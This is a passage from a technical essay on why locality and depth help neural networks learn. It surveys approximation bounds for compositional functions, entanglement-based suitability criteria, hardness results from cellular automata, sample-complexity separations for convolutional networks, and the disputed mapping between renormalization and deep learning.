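Suppose each function has m continuous derivatives of limited size, and the error must stay below ε everywhere. If we know only that a function of n variables is this smooth, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units, and no reasonable method of approximation does better. If the function also has a tree structure, a deep network with the same structure needs only about (n−1)ε^(−2/m) units. Ignoring constant factors, with eight inputs, one derivative and an error of 0.1, the shallow network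 needs 100 million units and the deep one needs 700. With sixteen inputs, they need 10^16 and 1,500.

The proof applies the shallow result to each small function separately. A function of two variables takes about ε^(−2/m) units, and the tree has n−1 of these functions. Errors from the lower functions pass through the higher ones, which might amplify them. Poggio (2025), in *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality*, calculates that if no function magnifies a difference in its inputs more than K times, L levels give a total error of at most L × K^(L−1) × ε. With K = 2, this limit is 12ε for three levels and more than 10^31 × ε for a hundred, so the guarantee is of little use for a very deep composition unless its functions avoid magnifying errors.

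The result extends beyond trees with two branches to any function whose parts form a network without loops. Poggio and colleagues add up ε^(−d/m) over the parts, where d is the number of inputs to a part and m is its number of derivatives. The total number of inputs no longer appears in the exponent, and a part can have many inputs if it is smooth enough.

Poggio and colleagues therefore attribute the exponential advantage of convolutional networks to the small number of inputs to each function, not to weight sharing. In the example, sharing would make all the functions on one level identical, leaving three different functions to approximate instead of seven. This would reduce the separate weights from 700 units' worth to 300. Giving each function two inputs instead of eight reduced the number of units by a factor of more than 140,000. In the earlier count of filter weights, sharing reduced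 the number of weights more than locality did because that count compared layers with the same number of units, whereas this one compares the number of units needed to reach a given accuracy.

They call such functions "hierarchically local", meaning only that each part has few inputs. The theorem would still hold if h₁ combined x₁ with x₈. It also assumes no physics. It starts from a function with this structure and doesn't explain where the structure came from.

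Physics could still help explain why a particular network has the right connections. The deep network's connections must include those of the function. There are 315 ways to arrange eight inputs in a balanced tree of pairs, and more than 638 million ways to arrange sixteen. If the parts of real tasks combine neighbouring inputs, a designer can choose a suitable tree without searching. With a fully connected network, the designer doesn't need to choose, because the network contains all the trees that fit its size. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives a rate for such networks that depends on the largest number of inputs to any one part. So a deep network can represent compositional functions efficiently without local connectivity, although it then has many unused connections.

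Counting units or parameters also has a drawback, because modern networks often have more parameters than training examples. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, instead measure the overall size of the weights, multiplied across layers. Their bounds hold for any network above a certain width. For functions whose slope is limited but which need not be any smoother, their formula gives the factor by which the bound grows when the error is halved. This factor is 2^37 for a general function of eight variables and 2^18 for the eight-input tree. With sixteen inputs, the factors are 2^89 and 2^24. These bounds are upper limits on what a network needs, so they don't prove that the general function requires weights that large.

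The rate of ε^(−n/m) for shallow networks is for the worst smooth function of n variables, which may not be compositional. Some compositional functions are easy for shallow networks. The sum of eight numbers fits the tree, yet a single unit can compute it. The energy of an Ising grid of any size is a sum over neighbouring pairs, so one hidden layer is enough to compute it. A local target function therefore doesn't need a deep network if its local pieces are merely added together. Showing that depth is necessary requires a separate lower bound for the function in question, like the one Lin and colleagues proved for products. Poggio and colleagues list several more such bounds, but they are for specially constructed functions, not for tasks like recognizing a cat.

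### Everything a computer can do quickly

Poggio argues that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositional. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

In the proof, the calculation runs on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. What a cell contains after each step depends only on the symbols in and next to it and the state of the machine. We can therefore write the entire calculation as a circuit, with a layer for each step, in which every gate has at most three inputs. A small group of units can imitate each gate, which gives a deep network whose size is polynomial in the number of digits of precision. The locality in this proof comes from the machine doing the calculation and has nothing to do with how nature produced the data.

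In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) conclude from this theorem that compositional structure is very likely present in all current learning problems. That may be true, but the theorem covers such a broad class of functions that belonging to it explains little. The class includes parity, AES encryption and anything else a practical program computes. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn every function in the class from examples.

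The theorem also doesn't explain why there should be an efficient program that goes from a million pixels to "cat". It shows only that if such a program exists, then so does a deep network of polynomial size that does the same thing. The argument from physics is an attempt to explain why the program exists. The theorem's networks can also be impractically deep, since a calculation of a million steps becomes a circuit with about a million layers.

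### Entanglement across a split

The results so far would still hold if we shuffled the inputs, provided we shuffled the network's connections to match. In *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023) fix the connections and ask which data suit the network. They borrow a measure from quantum physics called entanglement, which describes how strongly two groups of particles depend on each other, and use it on ordinary data with an ordinary computer.

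Suppose each example has several inputs, each with a few possible values, and a label of +1 or −1. We can make a table with an entry for every combination of input values, giving the probability of that combination times its average label. If we split the inputs into two groups, we can write the table as a matrix, with a row for each combination of values in one group and a column for each combination in the other.

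Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of them a single column multiplied by a single row. In the standard way of choosing these pieces, their sizes are called the singular values, s₁, s₂ and so on. Let ρᵢ be sᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares. The entanglement across the split is then

−Σ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ

If a single piece makes up the whole matrix, the entanglement is zero. If there are r equally large pieces, it is ln r.

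If the label of two random bits is −1 only when both are 1, the matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), apart from a common factor. The rows are perpendicular and equally long, so the two singular values are equal. Each ρ is ½, and the entanglement is ln 2, about 0.69, which is the most a 2 by 2 matrix can have. If the label is instead −1 when the bits differ, the rows become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second row is the first multiplied by −1, so a single piece is enough and the entanglement is zero.

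The network in the theorem is a binary tree. Each node receives two lists of R numbers from the nodes below it, multiplies them together in various combinations, and passes a new list of R numbers upwards, where R is the network's width. The relevant splits separate the inputs below one node from all the others, so they divide the first half from the second, each quarter from the rest, and so on down to single inputs. Any such group of inputs affects the output only through R numbers, so the network's own table can't have entanglement above ln R across any of these splits.

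To compare the network with the data, Alexander and colleagues scale both tables to the same overall size and measure the distance between them. They proved two statements about this distance, for any ε up to ¼ and N inputs:

- If the network can get within ε of the data, then the entanglement across every one of these splits is at most ln R + 2ε ln D + 2√(2ε), where D is the number of rows or columns in the matrix, whichever is smaller.
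- If the entanglement across every one of these splits is at most ε² ln R / (8N − 12), then the network can get within ε of the data.

They describe this as a necessary and sufficient condition, but the two limits are far apart. For 32 bits, a width of 1,000 and ε = 0.1, data are certainly unsuitable if the entanglement between the two halves is above 10.0, and certainly suitable if the entanglement across every relevant split is below 0.0003. The largest possible value is 11.1, so the theorem leaves most cases undecided. Alexander and colleagues narrow the gap by also assuming that the singular values after the first R are small, in which case entanglement of about ln R is acceptable.

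The order of the inputs now matters. Suppose that 32 random bits form 16 pairs, and the label is +1 if the number of pairs with two 1s is even and −1 if it is odd. If partners are next to each other, no split into larger blocks separates them. The entanglement is never more than 0.69, and a tree of width 2 represents the data exactly. If the same bits are reordered so that each bit in the first half has its partner in the second half, the entanglement between the halves is 16 ln 2, or 11.1. The tree would then need a width of about 40,000 to get within 0.01 of the data.

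### From local dependence to low entanglement

This theorem is closer to the argument from physics than the others, because we can work out what local dependence among the inputs implies for entanglement. One example is a one-dimensional chain of spins in which only neighbours interact, with the labels "cold" and "hot". If we cut the chain in two, the halves depend on each other only through the two spins at the cut, so the matrix for each temperature has at most two pieces. The two temperatures together give at most four, so the entanglement is at most ln 4, or about 1.4, however long the chain is. A block in the middle of the chain has two ends, which raises the limit to ln 8. A tree of width 8 can represent these data exactly.

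The same reasoning gives a much weaker guarantee for images. A cut down the middle of a grid of a thousand by a thousand spins separates a thousand neighbouring pairs, so the limit on the entanglement is about 690. That is far less than the roughly 350,000 possible without locality, but a tree with a width of a few thousand can represent only about 8. Local dependence therefore keeps the entanglement low in a chain, and perhaps in some kinds of sound, but it does not by itself show that such a tree can represent large images. The actual entanglement may be well below the limit, but one would have to measure it to know.

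Alexander and colleagues measured entanglement in audio and image data, and found that it rose and accuracy fell as they swapped inputs at random. Those experiments used ordinary networks, but the theorem covers only the tree-shaped network with a polynomial nonlinearity, two labels and one particular loss. They extended the analysis from sequences to images but left ReLU, skip connections and nonlocal networks to future work. They also point out that the best networks for text are typically not local.

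A target function can also have low entanglement without being local. The parity of any number of random bits has zero entanglement across every split, so a tree of width 1 represents it exactly, but it depends on every bit and is hard for gradient descent to learn.

### Whether real tasks and real networks fit the proofs

All these theorems apply to cat photographs only if the function from pixels to "cat" needs a much larger network when flattened into fewer layers, or is built from small parts, or gives a table with low entanglement. Mathematics can't settle whether the function has any of these properties, and some evidence suggests that it may not. Lin and colleagues cite experiments on certain image classification tasks in which deeper networks did no better than shallower ones.

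Even if a real task has the right structure, the existence of an efficient solution doesn't mean that training will find it ("existence is not emergence", as *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) puts it). The network might instead reach good accuracy in a way the theorem doesn't describe.

Inferring the structure of the world from a network's success is also risky. As Danhofer and colleagues note, the same function can be broken into small parts in many ways, and nobody knows in general which one a trained network will use. All 315 balanced trees for multiplying eight numbers give the same answer with the same amount of computation. A network that multiplies them correctly may be using any of these trees, or none, regardless of the process that produced the numbers.

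## Proofs about what can be learned from examples

Local rules can carry out any computation, including one that scrambles its input beyond recovery. So even if every step of a generative process is local, it may be infeasible to learn to infer the cause from the data. The theorems that guarantee learning all assume more than locality.

### Local steps that hide their cause

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding one of a few values. At each time step, every cell's new value depends only on the old values in its neighbourhood. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2010), in *Cryptography by Cellular Automata or How Fast Can Complexity Emerge in Nature?*, use these automata to model computation in the physical world, where information travels only a limited distance in a unit of time. A single row of cells can simulate a Turing machine if each cell holds one symbol of the tape and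 the cell under the machine's head also holds the machine's state. A cellular automaton can therefore run any program, including one that encrypts messages.

A much simpler process can also hide its cause. Let the cause y be +1 or −1, and let a running product s start at y. At each step, the process tosses a coin to get +1 or −1, records the result, and multiplies s by it. After the last toss, it records s. If y is −1 and the tosses are +1, −1 and −1, the final s is −1, and the data are +1, −1, −1, −1. Multiplying all four numbers gives y, because each toss appears twice in the product (once by itself and once inside s) and cancels. But if any one number is missing, the other three are independent coin tosses that contain no information about y.

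Every step here has two inputs, yet no small part of the data helps predict y. Anyone who knows the rule can recover y immediately. Now suppose the process leaves some tosses out of the running product, always at the same secret positions, so the learner has to discover which numbers to multiply. As with the parities discussed earlier, linear algebra can do this from a modest number of examples, while gradient descent can get stuck. If some labels are also wrong, the equations become inconsistent and simple linear algebra fails too. The problem is then equivalent to decoding a random linear code, which cryptographers commonly assume to be infeasible for large codes.

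From that assumption, Applebaum and colleagues proved that a single step of a cellular automaton can compute a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. How hard a step is to reverse depends on the number of dimensions. In a row of cells with two possible values and a three-cell rule, we can reverse a step by sweeping from left to right and keeping track of which values of the last two cells are still possible. On a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells, the same sweep has to keep track of two whole rows, which have 2^2,000 possible contents. That is far fewer than the 2^1,000,000 possible contents of the whole grid, so spatial locality helps, but the sweep is still infeasible.

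Cryptographers also study generators that stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random. In Oded Goldreich's version, every output bit is computed by applying the same function to k input bits, which are chosen at random for each output. Such a generator is called "local" because each output bit depends on only a few input bits, though these need not be near one another. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) assumes that for any power s above 1, there is some fixed k and some function for which the generator stretches n bits to n^s bits that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell from coin tosses. One candidate function combines the parity of some of its inputs with a majority vote of the rest. The paper cites a conjecture that 83 inputs per output bit are enough to stretch n bits to n².

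The assumption is unproven. In *Pseudorandom Generators with Long Stretch and Low Locality*, Applebaum (2013) thought that local generators that add only a few bits probably exist, but that the case for longer outputs was less clear.

If the assumption holds, some simple functions are unlearnable. The proof treats the generator's hidden input as an unknown function. Each example lists k positions, and its label is the output bit that they produce. A learner that could predict new labels better than chance would show that the output wasn't random. Daniely and Vardi used this idea to derive hardness results for several kinds of function, including finite automata. A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a limited number, so it works in simple steps, much like the running product. Under the assumption, no efficient method can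 learn to predict the answers of every such automaton even slightly better than guessing, even though the inputs are coin tosses. This holds whatever form the learner's predictions take, so a different network design wouldn't help.

These are worst-case results. They show that some local processes are hard to reverse, but not that most are. Nobody designed the process that turns a cat into a photograph to be hard to reverse. Still, the results rule out any general theorem that local steps are enough for efficient learning.

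### A short pattern in a fixed place

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, studied a task in which locality does help. The input is a string of n bits, and the label is some function of k adjacent bits, whose position is the same in every input. The learner is not given the position or the function.

They proved that gradient descent can solve this with a convolutional network that has one hidden layer and filters of width k. The proof starts from filters with random signs, each of which, given a suitable bias, responds to exactly one pattern of k bits. For k = 10 there are 1,024 patterns, and about 95,000 random filters have a 99% chance of including dozens of detectors for every pattern. The output layer then only has to learn which detectors matter and where. The full theorem requires more filters, and the number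 grows exponentially with k, so the method is efficient only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

A fully connected network has a much harder task when the label is the parity of the k bits. Its random initialization treats all inputs alike, so ten adjacent bits are no easier to find than any other ten, and 1,000 bits contain about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight depends on how strongly the unit's response correlates with the correct parity. For any one response, the squared correlations with all the different parities add up to at most a constant, so their average is tiny. By the paper's formula, the expected square of the slope is below 10^−21 for each weight in the first layer. Gradient descent therefore has almost no signal to follow at the start.

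This result does not depend on weight sharing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz point out that the same proof works for a locally connected network without shared weights, because the pattern is always in the same position.

They also trained networks on rows of handwritten digits. Local connectivity helped when the label was the parity of the middle three digits. The convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every row length they tried, while the fully connected network fell to chance at 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, local connectivity hurt on short rows, where the fully connected network did much better than the other two. All three did poorly on long rows.

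### Counting the examples

A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one, so a proof that it needs more examples has to take the training method into account. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) used a symmetry of training to give such a proof in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* Suppose we rotate all the inputs in their d-dimensional space, so that each new number is a mixture of all the old pixels. A fully connected network that starts from Gaussian random weights and trains by ordinary gradient descent will make the same predictions as before, apart from random variation. It can't use the fact that the original numbers were pixels, so to learn the original task it has to be able to learn every rotated version too.

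In the simplest example, each picture has d pixels, exactly one of which is nonzero, and the label is that pixel's sign. After d/2 training examples, at least half of new pictures have their nonzero pixel in a position that was zero in every training picture. Such a picture is at right angles to all the training examples, and the symmetry leaves the network with no basis for a prediction, so its overall error is at least 25%. A filter that applies the same weight to every pixel can learn the rule from one example. Local connectivity without weight sharing wouldn't help, because the weights for a pixel that was always zero in training would still be untrained.

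The main theorem in "Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?" uses Gaussian random inputs with d coordinates, and the label records which half of the input has the larger sum of squares. To reach a certain fixed accuracy, a fully connected network needs a number of examples proportional to d², while a convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d. Roughly speaking, the d² arises because a rotation in d dimensions has d(d−1)/2 adjustable numbers.

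Training with Adam breaks the rotation symmetry, but a fully connected network still can't benefit from the order of the pixels. Li and colleagues show this with a texture task on a line of pixels, all black except for two white ones. The network has to decide whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. For a line of 1,000 pixels, the fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to get its average error down to 25%. With 99% probability, nine examples are enough to determine a convolutional network that makes no errors.

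Neither of these comparisons separates locality from weight sharing. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, separated them with a task closer to finding a cat in a photograph. An image consists of k patches of d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed but unknown signal multiplied by +1 or −1, and Gaussian noise covers the whole image. The label is the +1 or −1 that multiplies the signal.

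| Network | Examples needed | For k = d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | At least k²d | 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | Between kd and k(k + d) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | At most k + d | 200 |

These figures leave out constants, logarithms and a factor for the strength of the noise. Lahoti and colleagues explain that the fully connected network needs more samples by one factor of k because it has to learn where the patches are, and by another because it has to learn the signal separately in each patch. Local connectivity removes the first factor and weight sharing removes the second. In the example, each reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of at least 50.

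The lower bounds apply to training methods with the rotation symmetry (for the locally connected network, rotations within each patch). The upper bounds apply to networks with one hidden layer, an activation function that suits the task, and patches whose borders match those in the data. The proven gaps are also only polynomial. A million examples is far fewer than the 10^30 that the curse of dimensionality can require.

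### How fast the error falls

Locality has a much larger effect when the function inside each patch is complicated. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) studied this in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, using a method common in physics in which a "teacher" generates the target function and a "student" has to learn it from P examples. This lets researchers vary the structure of the target and the student's assumptions separately.

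Their teacher adds up random functions of t adjacent inputs, one for each patch of the input. A number α measures how smooth these functions are. The student uses kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point from the training values and a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Very wide networks behave like this if their weights hardly move during training. The student compares inputs patch by patch, with patches of s numbers. If s is at least t, and the teacher isn't too smooth for the student's kernel, the mean squared error falls as

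P^(−α/s)

The total number of inputs, d, does not appear in the exponent. For α = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples if each patch has 3 numbers, and 512 times as many if each has 9. A fully connected student has s = d, so with a thousand inputs, halving its error takes 2^1,000 times as many examples.

The exponent comes from counting waves. Any function on a patch is a sum of waves, and the student learns the slowly varying ones first, about one per example. A wave on a patch of s numbers has one frequency for each number, so P examples cover only frequencies up to about P^(1/s). The error is the part of the target made up of waves above that limit.

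The student's patch size matters rather than the teacher's, because this kind of student can't learn that the target depends on only some of the numbers in a patch. If the student's patches are smaller than the teacher's, the error never falls to zero.

Weight sharing doesn't change the exponent. A student without it has to learn the same function again at each position, which multiplies the number of examples needed by the number of patches, at any level of accuracy. In the task of Lahoti and colleagues, locality and weight sharing gave savings of similar size because the signal in a patch was just d unknown numbers, so the number of examples needed grew only in proportion to the patch size. For a general smooth function, the patch size is in the exponent, so locality becomes far more important than weight sharing.

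Favero and colleagues derived the formula for the exponent using a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, although related results are rigorous in special cases, such as inputs on a regular lattice. They also derived a slower rate, again independent of d, for a student with a penalty on complicated functions, but the derivation relies on an unproven assumption about randomness. Their simulations matched the predicted exponents with only hundreds or thousands of examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the error also fell faster for students with smaller patches.

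Small patches alone probably don't explain the performance of real networks. Favero and colleagues quote exponents of about 0.3 to 0.5 for good networks on ImageNet. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 numbers, so by their formula α would have to be between about 8 and 14, which means the function would have to be very smooth. Either the functions are that smooth, or patches of real photographs vary in far fewer than 27 ways, or the networks are doing something that methods with a fixed measure of similarity can't.

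Their teacher also just adds its patches together, so one hidden layer is enough. Favero later extended the analysis to deep convolutional networks, again in the limit of infinite width, and found that these networks can adapt to the spatial scale of a local target.

### When the data themselves are local

All the positive results so far assume a local target. *Localized Diffusion Models* (Gottwald, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes local dependence in the data, which is closer to what the argument from physics supports. Diffusion models generate images and other data. During training, the computer adds noise to real examples, and a network learns to remove it. To do this, the network must estimate the score, which describes how the logarithm of the probability changes as each number in the data changes. The score is minus the slope of the Hamiltonian.

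If the Hamiltonian is local, the score is too, because changing one variable changes only the terms that contain it, and those terms involve only its neighbours. Learning the score of an image with D numbers then means learning D functions that each have few inputs.

Noise complicates this because it can make distant variables depend on each other directly, even if they didn't in the original data. Gottwald and colleagues proved that this dependence decays exponentially with distance if the original distribution is log-concave, which means roughly that it has a single peak. Restricting a network to inputs within some radius of each variable therefore causes an error that shrinks rapidly as the radius grows.

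The other source of error is the limited number of examples, N. This error falls as N^(−2γ/(m+2γ)), where m is the number of variables in the largest neighbourhood and γ reflects how easily a network can approximate the scores. For an ordinary diffusion model, D replaces m. If γ is 2 and D is 100, halving this error takes about 67 million times as many examples without localization, but fewer than 5 times as many with neighbourhoods of 5 variables.

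In one experiment, Gottwald and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 random time series with 101 steps each. The error was lowest at a radius of 12. A radius of 4 was too small to capture the correlations, and a radius of 35 introduced false correlations between distant moments. Restricting the network to nearby inputs can therefore help even when it discards some real information.

The theorem also assumes that the designer knows which variables are neighbours, which is usually true for pixels or moments in time. The need for a single peak is a more serious limitation for photographs, since pictures of cats and pictures of dogs presumably form separate clusters. But some such condition is necessary, because van Enter and colleagues showed that noise can destroy the locality of a cold magnet's Hamiltonian.

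Gottwald and colleagues saw a similar problem when they mixed time series of two kinds, one with a higher average than the other. The localized model generated "chimera" series that began as one kind and continued as the other. Giving the network the average of the whole series as an extra input fixed this. A purely local model of animal pictures might likewise put a cat's head on a dog's body. To avoid that, it would need some information about the whole picture, such as which animal it shows.

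### What locality needs in order to help

First, the function inside each neighbourhood must be feasible to learn. A learner can memorize the function's value for every pattern of ten bits, but not for every pattern of a hundred. Larger neighbourhoods are feasible only if the function is smooth or simple, like the signal in Lahoti and colleagues' task.

The learner also has to know which inputs are neighbours, or be able to find out. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz note that shuffling the bits in their task makes finding the relevant ones a well-known hard problem, which searching over network designs does not avoid. Their bits are independent coin tosses, so the inputs contain no information about the original order. In photographs, adjacent pixels usually have similar values, so a learner could in principle reconstruct the grid from shuffled images without any labels. Local dependence in the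 data can therefore help a learner discover that the target is local.

Gradient descent usually needs a third condition, that small parts of the input correlate detectably with the label. Suppose an image has 101 patches, each of which independently gives +1 or −1 according to some local rule. If the label is the majority vote, each patch agrees with it about 54% of the time, and about 1,400 examples are enough to distinguish this clearly from chance. The learner can therefore work out the rule for each patch separately. If the label is the product of all 101 values, each patch agrees with it exactly half the time, and so does the product of any 100 of them. The learner then can't make progress one patch at a time, even though the label combines the same local values.

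In a task with many levels, the smallest parts must still be correlated with the label, as they are in some artificial hierarchies such as the random hierarchy model. Alternatively, the data may include the intermediate steps. If the coin-toss process also recorded its running product after every toss, each step would be a function of two inputs with only four cases, and a learner could work out the whole chain from a few examples.

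## Renormalization and networks trained on magnets

If the argument from physics is right, a good network should process the levels of its data from small to large. Physicists have a method for doing this, the renormalization group, which repeatedly replaces small-scale variables with fewer larger-scale ones. Some have proposed that the layers of a deep network do the same. Magnets are a good test of this idea because physicists know what the result should be at every level.

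### One step of coarse-graining

A renormalization step divides an Ising grid into blocks of two by two spins and replaces each block with one variable that summarizes it, such as the average of its four spins. The new grid has a quarter as many variables, and neighbours are twice as far apart. The probability of a coarse pattern is the total probability of all the fine patterns that produce it, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the new grid's Hamiltonian. After three steps, each variable summarizes 64 of the original spins.

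The parameters of the Hamiltonian usually change from step to step. Physicists call a parameter relevant if it grows, irrelevant if it shrinks towards zero, and marginal if it stays the same. Kenneth Wilson realized that nearly all parameters are irrelevant, which is why a few numbers can describe a magnet made of an enormous number of atoms.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of images. The brightness φ varies smoothly across the picture, and the Hamiltonian is

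H = ∫ [y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + …] d²r

The first term depends on the brightness itself, the second on how steeply it changes, and the third on how sharply it curves. Averaging over blocks of b by b pixels multiplies the parameter yᵢ by b^(2−2i).

The exponent comes from a change of units. Each new pixel covers b² old ones, which multiplies every term by b². But brightness changes b times as much between neighbouring new pixels as between neighbouring old ones, so each derivative brings in a factor of 1/b. The second term contains the square of one derivative, which cancels the b². The third contains the square of a double derivative, which leaves 1/b². With b = 2, three steps multiply y₀ by 64, leave y₁ unchanged and divide y₂ by 64. (Lin and colleagues call y₁ relevant, but by their own formula it is marginal.)

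Suppose that two classes of pictures differ only in y₂, which mainly affects the fine texture. After three steps of block averaging, the difference is 64 times smaller, so a classifier that sees only the averaged pictures has very little information for telling the classes apart. If the classes differ in y₀ instead, averaging does much less harm. Whether block averaging is a sensible first step therefore depends on which parameter determines the label.

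### What happens to locality

The toy Hamiltonian keeps its form under averaging, but the Hamiltonian of a magnet generally doesn't. The easiest case is a chain of spins. We can coarse-grain it by removing every other spin, which means adding up the probabilities for that spin's two possible values. Let J be the coupling between neighbours, with the temperature already included, and let a and b be the neighbours of a removed spin. The sum is

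e^(J(a+b)) + e^(−J(a+b))

which equals 2 cosh 2J if a and b agree and 2 if they don't. A direct coupling J′ between a and b would have the same effect, apart from a constant factor, if

tanh J′ = tanh² J

The result is another chain in which only neighbours interact, so locality is preserved exactly. The coupling shrinks toward zero with each step, from 1 to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, as expected in a system that never becomes a magnet.

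On a square grid, we can remove every other spin, in the pattern of a chessboard's black squares. The four neighbours of each removed spin then interact in every pair and all together, as in the earlier example of a hidden central spin. Each removed spin adds ⅛ ln cosh 4J to the strength of each pair interaction, and ⅛ ln cosh 4J − ½ ln cosh 2J to that of the four-spin interaction. At the critical temperature, where the magnet is on the verge of ordering, J is about 0.441 and the strengths are as follows.

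| Interaction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.441 | 0.275 |
| Diagonal neighbours | 0 | 0.137 |
| Four spins around a removed one | 0 | −0.036 |

In the thinned grid, the coupling between nearest neighbours is twice as strong as the diagonal coupling, because two removed spins contribute to each nearest-neighbour pair. The next step is harder because the spins to be removed now interact with one another, and each further step creates interactions between more distant spins. Physicists usually keep the strongest few interactions and drop the rest. Lin and colleagues' statement that blocks interact almost entirely with neighbouring blocks is therefore an approximation, and its quality depends on the method of coarse-graining. In this example, the diagonal coupling is too strong to neglect.

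### An exact mapping

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, argued that the connection between layers and coarse-graining is more than an analogy. Their networks are restricted Boltzmann machines, which work differently from the classifiers described so far. Such a machine has a layer of visible spins v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden spins h. Every visible spin has a connection to every hidden spin, but there are no connections within a layer. The energy is

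E(v,h) = Σ bⱼhⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ + Σ cᵢvᵢ

and the probability of a pair of patterns is e^(−E)/Z. Training uses no labels. It adjusts the weights w and the biases b and c until the visible patterns that the machine generates have nearly the same distribution as the data. To build a deep network, engineers train one machine, use its hidden patterns as the data for a second machine, and so on.

The other side of the mapping is a method that the physicist Leo Kadanoff introduced. It uses a function T(v,h) that links the fine spins v to the coarse spins h. The coarse Hamiltonian H′ comes from summing over all fine patterns:

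e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

Mehta and Schwab call the step exact if T meets the trace condition,

Σₕ e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v

This makes e^T the probability of each coarse pattern given the fine one. For example, if each coarse spin copies the majority of a block of three, e^T is 1 for the pattern of majorities and 0 for every other pattern.

The mapping consists of one equation, T = −E + H, where H is the Hamiltonian of the data. If we substitute this into Kadanoff's formula, H cancels and the right-hand side becomes Σᵥ e^(−E), which is the probability of the hidden pattern multiplied by Z. The coarse-grained Hamiltonian is therefore the Hamiltonian of the hidden spins. Substituting the same equation into the trace condition gives

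Σₕ e^(−E(v,h)) = e^(−H(v))

which means that the machine reproduces the distribution of the data perfectly. An exact renormalization step thus corresponds to perfect training.

The algebra is correct but so general that we can't learn much from it. As Mehta and Schwab point out, it doesn't depend on the form of E and holds for any Boltzmann machine. It would hold even if every hidden spin combined visible spins scattered across the grid, or if there were more hidden spins than visible ones, because the equation defines T from whatever E the training has produced. Real training is also imperfect, and it uses a different approximation: Kadanoff's method adjusts T to bring the free energies (−ln Z) of the fine and coarse systems together, whereas training is meant to match the whole distribution of visible patterns.

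### The dispute over the trace condition

The first version of the paper by Lin and colleagues, which Lin and Tegmark wrote without Rolnick, included a counterexample to the mapping. In it, two systems have equal free energies, but their visible spins have different distributions.

A simple example has one visible spin that is equally likely to point up or down, so H = 0 and Z = 2. Suppose we add a hidden spin, also equally likely to point either way, and change the energy so that the visible spin points up three times out of four. Adding the right constant to the energy keeps Z for the combined system at 2, so the free energy is unchanged even though the distribution of the visible spin is wrong.

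In their reply, *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*, Schwab and Mehta (2016) agreed that equal free energies are not enough and denied having claimed otherwise. Their mapping requires the trace condition, which the counterexample violates. In the one-spin version, the sum that should always be 1 is 1.5 when the visible spin points up and 0.5 when it points down. The trace condition implies equal free energies, but the converse is false. The 2014 paper had stated the implication as "if and only if", which Schwab and Mehta said was a typo.

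They won that point, but the published version of Lin and colleagues' paper raises a better objection, that even the trace condition is too weak to define renormalization. Any two systems that don't interact satisfy it, so a cat in a thermal bath would count as a renormalized dog. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* by de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020) reaches a similar conclusion. The product of the distributions of the visible and hidden patterns satisfies the equations that the mapping relies on, even though the hidden spins in that product contain no information about the visible ones.

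Lin and colleagues also argue that renormalization needs someone to specify which features matter. Physicists keep large-scale quantities such as the magnetization because those are what they want to predict. Raw data don't specify which features to keep, so in their view renormalization is closer to supervised feature extraction, a special case of computing a nearly sufficient statistic. The pictures that differ only in y₂ support this view, since the right coarse-graining for them depends on the label.

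Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, accept that relevance depends on what we want to know, but reply that a network trained without labels still extracts features of some kind, and that researchers can find out which. The mapping doesn't determine which features these are. It shows that a perfectly trained machine obeys equations that exact renormalization also obeys, but not that hidden spins represent local blocks, that they keep the large-scale information, or that the next layer repeats the same step. It also doesn't cover networks that learn from labels, such as image classifiers.

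### Blocks that nobody built in

Mehta and Schwab trained a stack of machines on samples from a 40 by 40 Ising grid slightly above the critical temperature. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins, so each was a quarter the size of the one before, as if spins had been grouped into two-by-two blocks. Although the network had no information about which spins were neighbours, after training each hidden spin depended mainly on one compact patch of the grid, and the patches grew from layer to layer. The 25 spins in the top layer were enough to reconstruct a sample's large-scale appearance.

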